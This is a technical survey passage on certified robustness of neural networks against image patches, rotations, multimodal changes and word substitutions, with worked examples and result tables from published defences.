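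Seferis and colleagues also prove that the radius is valid for the true label if the judge errs less than half the time, assuming that it is equally likely to err in either direction. Without this assumption, the certificate covers only the judge's label. For example, suppose 60% of answers are harmless, and the judge labels all of them correctly but also labels 40% of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 76% of all answers harmless. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 0.35 instead of 0.13, although the judge is wrong only 16% of the time.

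### Changes to both inputs at once

A certificate for the image assumes that the text is unchanged, and vice versa. Suppose a filter flags 90% of the noisy copies of an input as unsafe, and changing either the image or the text alone could lower this to 60%. Changing both might still lower it below half, so the two certificates do not guarantee the result when both change.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) covers attacks that change a limited number of elements, such as pixels or sound frames, in each input. Its classifier takes a vote over random samples that keep only a few elements of each input. Suppose a camera image and a depth image have 10,000 pixels each, and every sample keeps 100 pixels from each image. If the attacker changes 10 pixels in each image, a sample has a chance of about 0.904 × 0.904, or 82%, of containing none of them. At most about 18% of the votes can then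 change, so in a choice between two classes, a class with more than about 68% of the votes is certain to win. Wang and colleagues tested the method on finding roads in camera and depth images and on recognising emotions from video and sound.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers an attacker who may both add up to d tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of the text and change the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. The defender replaces some of the tokens at the end with random ones, adds Gaussian noise to the image and then denoises it.

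The proof extends the worst-case argument for Gaussian noise. Each noisy copy has a random text and a random image, and the attack multiplies the copy's probability by a text factor and an image factor. In the worst case, the filter flags the copies with the lowest product of the two factors. For each noisy text, the flagged images form a half-space whose boundary position depends on the text. A search over a single threshold finds the boundaries that match the measured vote, and a formula then gives the lowest share of flagged copies after the attack.

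Delattre and colleagues tested a safety filter, LLaVA-Guard, on 400 memes whose image and text are each harmless alone but hateful together. On the 100 for which at least one method gave a useful certificate, the average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also add one token, compared with 3.99 for smoothing the image alone. The certificates covered 3.07 added tokens on average, and almost none covered five or more. A full set of joint certificates took about 500 seconds per meme. Sampling parts of each input independently, as in MMCert, gave no certificates on these memes, probably because the samples lost the connection between image and text.

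These radii depend on a very low threshold for flagging. The filter flags an input as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of votes are unsafe, and four unsafe votes out of 10,000 are enough to establish this with 99% confidence. An attacker must therefore suppress almost every unsafe vote to get a hateful meme through. At this threshold, the filter also blocks a harmless meme if LLaVA-Guard misclassifies even one in 20,000 noisy copies of it.

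## Certificates against image patches, rotations and other visible changes

An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign replaces a few pixels completely, and a tilted camera changes almost every pixel. People notice both changes and still recognise the sign, but the altered images lie far outside the norm balls of the previous sections. Balls large enough to contain them would also contain images that show something else, so certificates for visible changes use different perturbation sets, such as all images that differ from the original only within one small square, or all rotations by up to 30 degrees.

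### When a certified answer should have changed

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for images inside a certified ball that show a different digit from the original. Given a handwritten digit, their program found the most similar training image of another digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it as far as an ℓ∞ limit permitted. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labeled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the answers agreed on a new digit. At a limit of 0.4, 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

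The team then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that radius. It gave the original label to 96% of the program's images, but its labels matched the people's on only 63% of those images and on 12% of the handmade ones. The certificates are mathematically correct, but many of them guarantee that the network will give the original label to images whose correct label has changed.

This affects other results on handwritten digits too. At a limit of 0.3, the program changed 21% of the images enough that people labeled them differently. SortNet, one of the Lipschitz networks described earlier, has a certified accuracy of 93.40% at that radius. If the 21% holds for the whole test set, at least 14% of the digits have a certificate that covers an image most people would read as another digit.

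For photographs, the published radii are still well below this range. Tramèr and colleagues show a change with an ℓ2 length of 19 that replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, whereas the ImageNet certificates in the previous sections reach a radius of about 3. They also cite work that fooled people on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255. But training for small radii can still do harm, since digit networks trained for radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an undefended network did.

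A better distance measure would help, but a perfect one would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Finding such a measure is as hard as classifying images perfectly, because with it, one could classify any image by finding the nearest labeled example. Researchers instead specify particular attacks and certify against those.

### Counting the votes a patch can reach

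In a patch attack, the attacker chooses a square region anywhere in the image and fills it with any content. The defender knows the size of the square but not its position. The earliest certified defence used interval bounds. For 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, it had a certified accuracy of 30.3% and a clean accuracy of 47.8%. Its designers thought it unlikely to work on ImageNet.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) adapts an earlier defence against attackers who change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. The earlier defence classifies many copies of the image, each showing only a few randomly chosen pixels, and takes a vote. It works badly against patches because scattered pixels are likely to include part of the patch. In an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four random pixels include part of the patch 46% of the time,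 while a 2 × 2 block does so only 25% of the time. Levine and Feizi therefore keep adjacent pixels, and found that keeping columns worked best.

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, and a classifier can label it from a single column 4 pixels wide, with everything else blanked out. The column can start at any of 32 positions if it wraps around the edge, which gives 32 votes. A 5 × 5 patch that begins at position 10 occupies positions 10 to 14, so it touches the columns that start at positions 7 to 14 and can influence 8 votes. In general, a patch of width m touches m + s − 1 columns of width s.

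The other 24 columns look exactly as they did before the attack, so their votes cannot change. At worst, the attacker takes 8 votes from the leading class and gives them all to one rival, which reduces the lead by 16. The certificate is therefore valid if

votes for the leader − votes for any rival > 2 × (m + s − 1)

A vote of 25 to 7 is enough for a certificate, but at 24 to 8 the attacker can force a tie. The leader needs fewer votes when several rivals split the rest. For example, 20 votes are enough if no rival has more than 3. Wider columns show more of the image and give more accurate votes, but the patch touches more of them.

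The random-pixel defence has to estimate its vote from a sample, because there are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose 45 pixels from a handwritten digit. The column defence has only 32 votes, so the defender can count them all and the certificate is deterministic. The column defence certified 57.58% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 × 5 patches, with a clean accuracy of 83.82%. On ImageNet, for patches covering 2% of the image, certified accuracy was 13.9% and clean accuracy 44.6%, since a narrow strip of a photograph often does not show enough to choose among 1,000 classes.

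The method works much better with a better base classifier. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) applies it to vision transformers and certifies 38.3% of ImageNet images at about the same patch size. Clean accuracy is 69.3%, still well below that of an undefended transformer.

### Two rounds of masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides a small part of the image instead of showing only a small part. An ordinary classifier usually recognises a photograph with a small square missing, so the method needs no special architecture. The defender prepares a set of masks so that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For a 32 × 32 patch on a 224 × 224 image, 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels are enough.

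One of the 36 masked images is then free of the patch, but the defender does not know which, and the attacker may control the answers on all the others. A second round of masks settles this:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every possible second mask. If the answer never changes, return it.
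3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

To certify a clean image, the defender checks that the classifier is right under every pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself. Suppose an image passes and an attacker adds a patch. Some mask M hides the patch completely, and every image that includes M looks the same as it did before the attack, so the classifier gets it right. The defence cannot return a wrong answer at any step:

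- In step 1, the answers cannot all be wrong, because the answer under M is right.
- In step 2, a wrong minority answer fails the test, because adding M as the second mask brings back the right answer.
- In step 3, the majority answer cannot be wrong, because the right answer under M would then have been in the minority and passed step 2.

The table gives Xiang and colleagues' ImageNet results with a vision transformer as the classifier. PatchGuard is an earlier defence that relies on networks whose features each depend on only a small part of the image.

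| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column votes | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| PatchGuard | 54–55% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| PatchCleanser | about 84% | 66.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |

Without a defence, the same transformer has a clean accuracy of 84.8%, so the defence lowers it by less than one percentage point. No other method in this report certifies so many ImageNet images with so small a loss of clean accuracy, although a patch is a much narrower threat than a change to every pixel. The defence takes 0.67 seconds per image. Using fewer and larger masks reduces this to 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy against 2% patches falls to 44.3%.

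The guarantee depends on the assumed size and shape of the patch. A patch that no mask covers completely can defeat the defence. PatchGuard is even more sensitive, and according to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* it has no robustness against patches slightly larger than the assumed size. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that assumptions about size and placement often fail in practice, for instance in medical images, where artifacts can be irregular and spread over several regions.

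With more masks, PatchCleanser can also certify against rectangles of different shapes and against two patches at once. Every rectangle with an area of up to 1% of the image fits inside one of six rectangles, which range from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5 pixels. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against all of these rectangles, compared with 68.2% against squares only. It was 45.8% against two separate patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%.

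### Traffic signs and single-round masking

Masks are a problem when a small detail decides the class. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs and certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of them with normally trained networks. A mask over the centre of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, so 30, 50 and 80 look the same. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate.

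Training the networks on signs hidden by random pairs of the same masks, with central masks chosen more often, raised certified accuracy to between 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. The proof still applies because it holds for any classifier. With the better of the two networks, accuracy on signs with actual adversarial patches rose from 74.6% to 85.7%, but these patches targeted the network without its defence, so a stronger attack could reduce accuracy further.

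Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image, using only one round of masks. They place the masks so that at least six cover any patch. If the predictions on the masked images differ and one class has exactly six votes, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class.

The paper's theorems prove that each patch is covered by six masks, but not that this voting rule finds the right class. Suppose that, of the images in which a patch is still visible, the model classifies one correctly and assigns all the others to the same wrong class. The right class then has seven votes, so the rule returns the wrong majority class. Without an argument that excludes such patches, the 75.5% is not comparable to PatchCleanser's 62.1%. It is close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues measured for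 Minority Reports, a defence guaranteed only to raise an alarm when a patch is present. The single round is not necessarily faster either, since the formula in *CertMask* gives 1,176 masks in the setting for a 2% patch, more than the 666 pairs in PatchCleanser.

### Certifying an image that already carries a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate covers a clean image and all its patched versions, but a deployed system may receive an image that already has a patch. If that patch fools the classifier, the mask that hides it changes the prediction, so the predictions under the masks cannot all agree and the usual check fails.

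*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses up to four masks at once to certify such images as well. If the answers under pairs of masks disagree, it looks for one mask under which the answer stays the same when any three further masks are added. If it finds one, it returns this answer with a proof that changing the content of any single patch-sized square in the received image would not change the answer. If the attacker used only one patch of the assumed size, the original image differs from the received one only within such a square, so the proof covers the original too.

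The next table compares the method's ImageNet results with those of PatchCURE (a faster successor to PatchCleanser) and VOT (a descendant of the column-vote method). "Round trip" is the share of images for which a method gives the right answer and a certificate on both the clean image and every patched version.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, 16 × 16 patch | Round trip, 16 × 16 | Certified, 32 × 32 patch | Round trip, 32 × 32 |
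|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 81–82% | 63.5% | impossible | 53.4% | impossible |
| VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Fewer images qualify for the stronger guarantee, because the classifier has to be right under every combination of four masks. With a patch of 32 × 32 pixels, or 2% of the image, only about one image in six meets this condition. Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 images with patches. Of the attacked images that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned the right answer with a certificate for 35.1% at the smaller patch size and 24.8% at the larger one.

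### Bounding pixels over a range of angles

A rotation changes many pixels, but the attacker chooses only one number, the angle. A brightness change also takes one number, and a shift takes two. Even so, *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. Testing a finite grid of angles does not prove that a classifier is correct at the angles in between.

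DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, encloses the rotated images in linear bounds that an existing verifier can use. After a rotation, each pixel's position corresponds to a point between the original pixels, and its new value is a weighted average of the four nearest ones. As the angle θ changes, this value follows a complicated curve. DeepG places a straight line below the curve and another above it:

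Aθ + B ≤ pixel value ≤ Cθ + D

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, explain how it finds the lower line:

1. It computes the pixel's value at a number of sampled angles and fits the highest line, on average, that stays at or below all of them. Between the samples, the curve may still dip below this line.
2. It computes a Lipschitz constant L for the gap between the curve and the line as the angle changes.
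3. It divides the range into short intervals and measures the gap in the middle of each. Within an interval of width w, the gap cannot be smaller than this value minus L × w/2. DeepG lowers the line by the largest possible shortfall.

For example, suppose L is 0.1 per degree and the measured gaps are all zero. A single interval of 2 degrees would require lowering the line by 0.1. Splitting it into ten intervals of 0.2 degrees reduces the correction to 0.01. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the worst bound until the correction is precise enough.

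The lines are useful because they capture how pixel values change together. Suppose a bright edge moves from one pixel to its neighbour, so the first value falls from 1 to 0 while the second rises from 0 to 1. Separate intervals for the two pixels would allow both to be 1 at once. Lines that depend on the same angle exclude this, just as linear bounds improved on intervals for hidden neurons. The verifier can also divide the range of angles and check each part separately. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) relies on this division and uses plain intervals over many small parts, which makes each check very fast.

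DeepG is slow because it solves a separate linear program for every pixel. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues proved that the best line always touches at least one sampled value. A formula gives the best line through each sample, so a graphics processor can try all of these lines at once. Their version, Super-DeepG, is up to 526 times faster and about as precise. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bent lines instead of straight ones to follow the curve more closely, but Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues find that this approach is hard to scale to large networks.

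These proofs cover rotations that a computer applies to a stored image using a particular averaging formula. A camera that tilts or moves takes a new picture, in which the perspective may also have changed. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) extends linear bounds of this kind to changes of camera viewpoint.

### Voting over random transformations

TSS applies randomized smoothing to the parameters of a transformation, so it works with large networks but gives probabilistic certificates. The defender randomly transforms many copies of the image, for instance by making each one brighter or darker, and returns the class the network predicts most often.

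This works directly when applying a transformation twice equals applying it once with a different parameter. If the attacker adds b to every pixel and the defender adds a random number e, the result is the original image with b + e added. The attack therefore only shifts the distribution of the random number. If e is normal, the radius formula for Gaussian noise applies to b:

|b| < σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.2 and a vote share of p = 0.99, the certificate covers brightness changes of up to 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, as long as no values are clipped. On an ImageNet image of the usual size, such a change has an ℓ2 length of about 180, far beyond any ℓ2 certificate. The certificate can cover a change this large because it applies to only one direction in the 150,528-dimensional input space.

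Li, Rimanic and colleagues treat contrast, shifts and blur in a similar way. For blur, they found that drawing the random strength from an exponential distribution gives better certificates than drawing it from a normal distribution. This is plausible because blur can only add up, so its strength is never negative.

Rotation and scaling do not fit this scheme. Each rotation averages neighbouring pixels, so rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives a slightly blurrier picture than rotating it once by 30. To handle this interpolation error, TSS first rotates the image by many closely spaced angles and certifies each result against small ℓ2 changes. It then uses a Lipschitz bound to limit how far the image at any angle in between can be from the nearest sampled one. If every certified radius exceeds this bound, the certificates together cover the whole range of angles.

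With this method, TSS certified 30.4% of ImageNet images against all rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. TSS was the first to reach substantial certified accuracy against such transformations on ImageNet. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues reject smoothing for aircraft because they require deterministic guarantees.

### Outputs other than a single class

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to classifiers that can return several labels for one image. In segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, so there is one answer to certify per pixel. Yatsura and colleagues adapted derandomized smoothing to this task in 2023, as Zhou and colleagues note.

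Some networks output a number, such as a steering angle, rather than a class. For these, *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* certifies a range that contains the output for every allowed transformation. The user decides whether that range is narrow enough. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) covers networks that control a system from camera images in which several objects may move or change size in different ways.

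An object detector reports both what an object is and where it is, so a useful certificate has to guarantee that the detector still finds the object and that the reported position stays accurate. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues developed Super-DeepG with runway detection during landing in mind, but they define and verify only that the correct class keeps the highest score.

For systems that combine several sensors, a certificate must also specify which inputs the attacker can change. The MMCert certificates for finding roads, described in the previous section, allow a limited number of changed pixels anywhere in both the camera image and the depth image, so they also cover patches. But MMCert samples pixels independently and does not use the fact that a patch's pixels are next to each other.

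## Bounding text classifiers under word changes

If each word of a 20-word sentence has five permitted substitutes, an attacker can choose among 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, versions of the sentence. All of these versions draw on the same 120 words, each of which the network first converts into a list of numbers called a word vector. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) put a box around the vectors of the original word and its substitutes at each position, then used interval arithmetic to carry the boxes through the network, which bounds its output for every combination of substitutes in one calculation.

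### Choosing the substitutes

The substitution lists came from an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues. The candidates for a word are its eight nearest neighbours within a maximum distance, in a set of word vectors that keeps words of opposite meaning far apart. A language model then rejects candidates that make the text much less likely.

Alzantot's attack could replace the same word several times, so the word's meaning could drift further with each replacement. Jia and colleagues allow only one replacement per word, taken from the original word's list of substitutes. Reviews in the IMDB film review collection still have a median of 10³¹ permitted versions each and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

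### From word lists to boxes

The box around a word and its substitutes runs from the smallest to the largest value of each coordinate. Suppose the word vectors have two coordinates, and "good" at (0.8, 0.2) can be replaced by "great" at (1.0, 0.5) or "decent" at (0.5, 0.1). The box runs from 0.5 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. It also contains points that match no word, such as (0.5, 0.5), and these loosen the bounds. For a neuron that subtracts the second coordinate from the first, the three words give 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, but the box allows anything from 0 to 0.9.

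Computing this neuron's value for each word before forming an interval gives the exact range, 0.4 to 0.6. Jia and colleagues therefore put a trainable layer between the standard word vectors and the boxes, so training can arrange the vectors to fit tightly into boxes. Without this layer, or with the boxes formed before it, they could not train a convolutional network to a certified accuracy above 52.2%, which is hardly better than guessing between two classes.

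Text networks also use operations that image networks of the time did not need. Some multiply two uncertain numbers, and the smallest and largest products always occur at a combination of the two numbers' limits, so four multiplications are enough. Others use softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

weight of word c = exp(score of c) / (sum of exp(score) over all words)

The weight is largest when the score of c is at its upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits.

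As with image classifiers, training mixes the ordinary loss with the interval loss and gradually enlarges the boxes, here over 20 to 50 passes through the data. Starting with full-size boxes lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by about five percentage points.

### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues tested networks on two tasks. On IMDB, the network classifies a review as positive or negative. On SNLI, it classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may change only the second sentence. "Sampled substitutions" in the table means ordinary training with four randomly altered copies of each text. A bag-of-words network ignores word order.

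| Task and network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| | sampled substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| | interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, bag of words | ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| | sampled substitutions | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| | interval bounds | 75.0% | 72.7% |

For the IMDB network with interval training, the true robust accuracy on the tested reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, a range that few image results match for tightness. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. An LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a memory, reached only 63.0% certified accuracy on IMDB, probably because the intervals widen at every word.

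A network can also obtain certificates by relying on words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of the substitution lists, since these words never change. Training on the bounds would push the network to do this, so Jia and colleagues deleted all such words from the IMDB reviews.

### Limiting the number of changes

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, let the attacker change at most δ words or characters. Boxes cannot express such a limit, because they let every position change at once. Huang and colleagues instead start from the M texts that differ from the original x by a single substitution. If p is the list of vectors for one of these texts, they move it δ times as far from the original:

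x + δ × (p − x)

Any text with δ substitutions is the average of δ such points, so it lies inside the shape whose corners are x and these points. A first-layer neuron takes its lowest and highest values at corners, so the verifier only has to run the first layer on M + 1 inputs. If each substitution in a 50-word text can move a neuron by up to 0.1, the boxes allow a total movement of 5, while the corners for δ = 3 allow only 0.3. From the second layer on, the method uses ordinary intervals.

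The limit on changes keeps the number of texts small enough that Huang and colleagues could also check them all and compute the exact robust accuracy. With three changes, a film-review sentence from the SST collection had up to 5,136 versions with synonyms and 1.4 million with typos, which replace a character with a neighbouring one on the keyboard.

| Data and permitted changes | Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Exact robust accuracy |
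|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 typos | ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, 3 synonyms | ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | interval bounds | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, 2 typos | ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
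| | interval bounds | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

Under attack, the adversarially trained network seems as robust to three typos as the interval-trained one, but its exact robust accuracy is 47 points lower. With synonyms, there are far fewer texts to search, and the two networks are within two points of each other. All these networks are shallow, and Huang and colleagues expect the bounds to loosen with depth.

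### Do the substitutes preserve meaning?

These certificates are useful only if the listed substitutions preserve the correct label. Jia and colleagues rely on Alzantot's finding that people gave the altered texts the same label as the originals, but the altered reviews in their own appendix are less reassuring. The attack replaced "worst" with "toughest", "badly written" with "desperately written", and "bad" with "wicked", a word some readers would take as praise. Huang's synonyms, from a database of paraphrases, include "aloud" for "loudly", so that a film "fails aloud". SNLI is more sensitive to substitutions because its labels depend on exact relations between sentences. If the first sentence mentions a child, a second sentence about a child may follow from it, but it no longer follows when "child" is changed to "infant" in the second sentence.

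Jia and colleagues considered making a network robust by giving all neighbouring words the same vector. But neighbours have neighbours of their own, so small shifts in meaning add up, and this method would have merged 19,122 of the 50,000 words into one group containing "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The lists also omit many harmless rewordings. Another 24,389 words, almost half of the vocabulary, have no substitutes at all, and the certificates do not cover inserted words, deleted words or paraphrases that reorder a sentence. A certified accuracy of 74.2% means that no combination of listed substitutes changes the answer for that share of reviews, although some of those combinations arguably should change it.

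### Why attention is hard to bound

Transformers are harder to bound because, when the input is uncertain, attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies them by fixed weights. Attention replaces each word's vector with a weighted average over all words. For every pair of words, the network takes the dot product of a query vector computed from one word and a key vector computed from the other. Softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights, which then multiply a third set of vectors, the values.

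Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended CROWN's linear bounds to these operations. Suppose a query entry q and a key entry k both lie between 1 and 2. Then (q − 1)(k − 1) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

q × k ≥ q + k − 1

The bound is exact when q or k equals 1, but at q = k = 2 it gives 3 instead of 4. Starting from (2 − q)(2 − k) gives another valid bound, 2q + 2k − 4, which is exact at q = k = 2 but too low by 1 at q = k = 1. Shi and colleagues proved that the two bounds are equally tight on average over the whole range, and they always use the first kind. Upper bounds work the same way.

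For softmax, the method bounds each exponential from above by a straight line between its endpoints and from below by a tangent. It adds up these bounds, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplies each exponential's bounds by those of the reciprocal. The tangent has to touch the curve less than 1 above the lower limit of the score. Otherwise, the lower bound on the exponential could fall to zero, and the reciprocal would have no upper bound.

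Layer normalization causes a similar problem. It subtracts the average of the numbers representing a word and divides by their standard deviation. If each number could be either above or below the average, the linear lower bound on its squared deviation is 0, so the bounds cannot rule out division by a number close to zero. Shi and colleagues removed the division from their networks, so their certificates apply to a modified transformer. For a one-layer network trained on Yelp reviews, removing it lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 91.5% and raised the average certified ℓ2 radius from 0.13% to 48% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the answer.

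Every output of attention depends on every word, which makes CROWN's backward calculation slow. Shi and colleagues carry the linear formulas forward through attention, tracking only their dependence on the words that may change, and backward through the other layers. On small networks for Yelp, this combination took 26 seconds, compared with 140 for the fully backward calculation, and gave almost the same certified radii.

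### Certified radii and depth

In the main tests, one word vector could move by a limited ℓ2 distance. The networks had one to three layers, and the table gives average radii for ten sentences of up to 32 words. For the last column, Shi and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary and measured the distance to the nearest one that changed the network's answer.

| Data | Layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the answer |
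|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| | 2 | 0.0000002 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| | 2 | 0.0000004 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| | 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

As networks get deeper, the distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changes, but on Yelp the certified radius falls from about half of that distance to 7% of it. Deeper networks aren't easier to fool by this measure, so the decline probably comes mostly from looser bounds. Words such as "terrible" and "best" tend to have the smallest radii, while full stops and "the" tend to have the largest, so the bounds do reflect which words the network relies on.

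Unlike a list of substitutes, a perturbation set defined as a ball around a word vector includes every word whose vector lies inside it, whether or not that word has the same meaning. The ball may contain no other word, in which case the certificate covers no change that an attacker could type. The radius alone does not show whether the ball contains other words.

### Zonotopes and larger transformers

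DeepT, which Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, uses zonotopes instead of pairs of linear bounds. A zonotope writes each number in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols e₁, e₂ and so on, each of which can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Suppose q = 1.5 + 0.5e and k = 1.5 − 0.5e, so that one factor rises as the other falls. Their product is

q × k = 2.25 − 0.25e²

which lies between 2 and 2.25. Intervals forget the connection and allow anything from 1 to 4. Zonotopes handle sums exactly but products only approximately, as *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes, because terms such as e² do not fit the format. Here the verifier can replace −0.25e² with −0.125 + 0.125e′, where e′ is a new symbol.

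Each operation adds new symbols, which slow the calculation, so verifiers remove some along the way and lose some precision. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) lists this reduction as one of DeepT's two main techniques. The other adds the condition that softmax weights sum to 1. If two words each have a value of 10 and a weight between 0.3 and 0.7, bounding the weights separately allows a weighted average between 6 and 14, but the true average is always 10 because the weights sum to 1.

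Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improve the linear bounds on products. In the example with q and k between 1 and 2, the larger of the two lower bounds is always valid and tighter than either alone. It equals

(q + k − 1) + ReLU(q + k − 3)

This makes it possible to reuse the methods for bounding a ReLU, including α-CROWN's search for the best slope. Liu and colleagues tested ten models on 1,400 verification tasks, and their method was more precise than Shi's on most of them, though somewhat slower.

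Shi and colleagues left out BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, because they considered it too hard to bound tightly. Liu and colleagues include TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, in their test set, but still describe transformer verification as at a very early stage. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) certified BERT itself by a majority vote over random word substitutions, a method the next section covers.

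### Regions around whole sentences

The safenlp benchmark from the verification competition leaves the language model out of the proof, so the verifier does not have to handle attention. A separate model turns each sentence into an embedding, a single list of numbers, and a small ReLU network classifies the embedding. The verifier must prove that the class stays the same throughout a region around the embedding. This is an ordinary verification problem, which is why the leading tool could settle every instance.

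*NLP Verification* (2024) reports that a region of embedding space small enough to verify tends to contain few new sentences with the same meaning, and that enlarging it makes verification harder. The paper uses the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between geometric regions and the meanings they are supposed to capture. To reduce this gap, it generates altered versions of a sentence, computes their embeddings and encloses them in a shape. The tool ANTONIO produces benchmarks this way.

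Even a box of this kind can miss most new paraphrases. If a new embedding has a 95% chance of falling within the box's range on each of 30 coordinates, and the coordinates are independent, it has only a 21% chance of falling inside the box. A counterexample is a point in the box where the class changes, and that point may not be the embedding of any sentence. The counterexamples that verifiers find on safenlp therefore do not necessarily correspond to texts that would fool the system.

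### Lipschitz constants for edit distance

None of these methods covers inserted or deleted characters. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, address such changes with LipsLev, a method that limits how much the margin can change per edit. Their classifier turns each character into a vector, applies filters to every window of 5 or 10 consecutive characters, adds up the results over the whole text and computes class scores from the sums. For classes y and j, the paper gives the constant

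G = ‖w_y − w_j‖ × M(K) × M(E)

where w_y and w_j are the final weights of the two classes. M(K) adds up the size of the filter weights at each position of the window, and M(E) is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater. The certified number of edits is the margin divided by G, rounded down.

The reasoning is sound for replacements. A replaced character appears once at each position of the window, so its total effect on the sums is at most M(K) × M(E). An insertion in the middle of a text also changes which of the original characters share a window, so the constant can be too small.

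As a small example, let "a" stand for 1 and "b" for −1, and let two filters compute the first character minus the last and the first plus the last in each ten-character window. After a ReLU, the margin is the sum of the first filter's outputs minus the sum of the second's. All three factors of G are then 2, so G = 8. For the text "ab" repeated ten times, with zeros beyond both ends, the margin is 20 − 9 = 11, and the formula certifies one edit. But doubling the tenth character, which is one edit, changes the margin to 12 − 17 = −5, and the other class wins.

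With ten-character windows, a safe constant for a single layer of filters can be up to ten times as large, which could remove many of the certificates. The results below are therefore best read as estimates. For one edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran the network on every text one edit away from the original, up to 85,686 for a news item, which gives the exact robust accuracy. For two edits this would have taken too long, so the only upper limit on robust accuracy comes from an attack.

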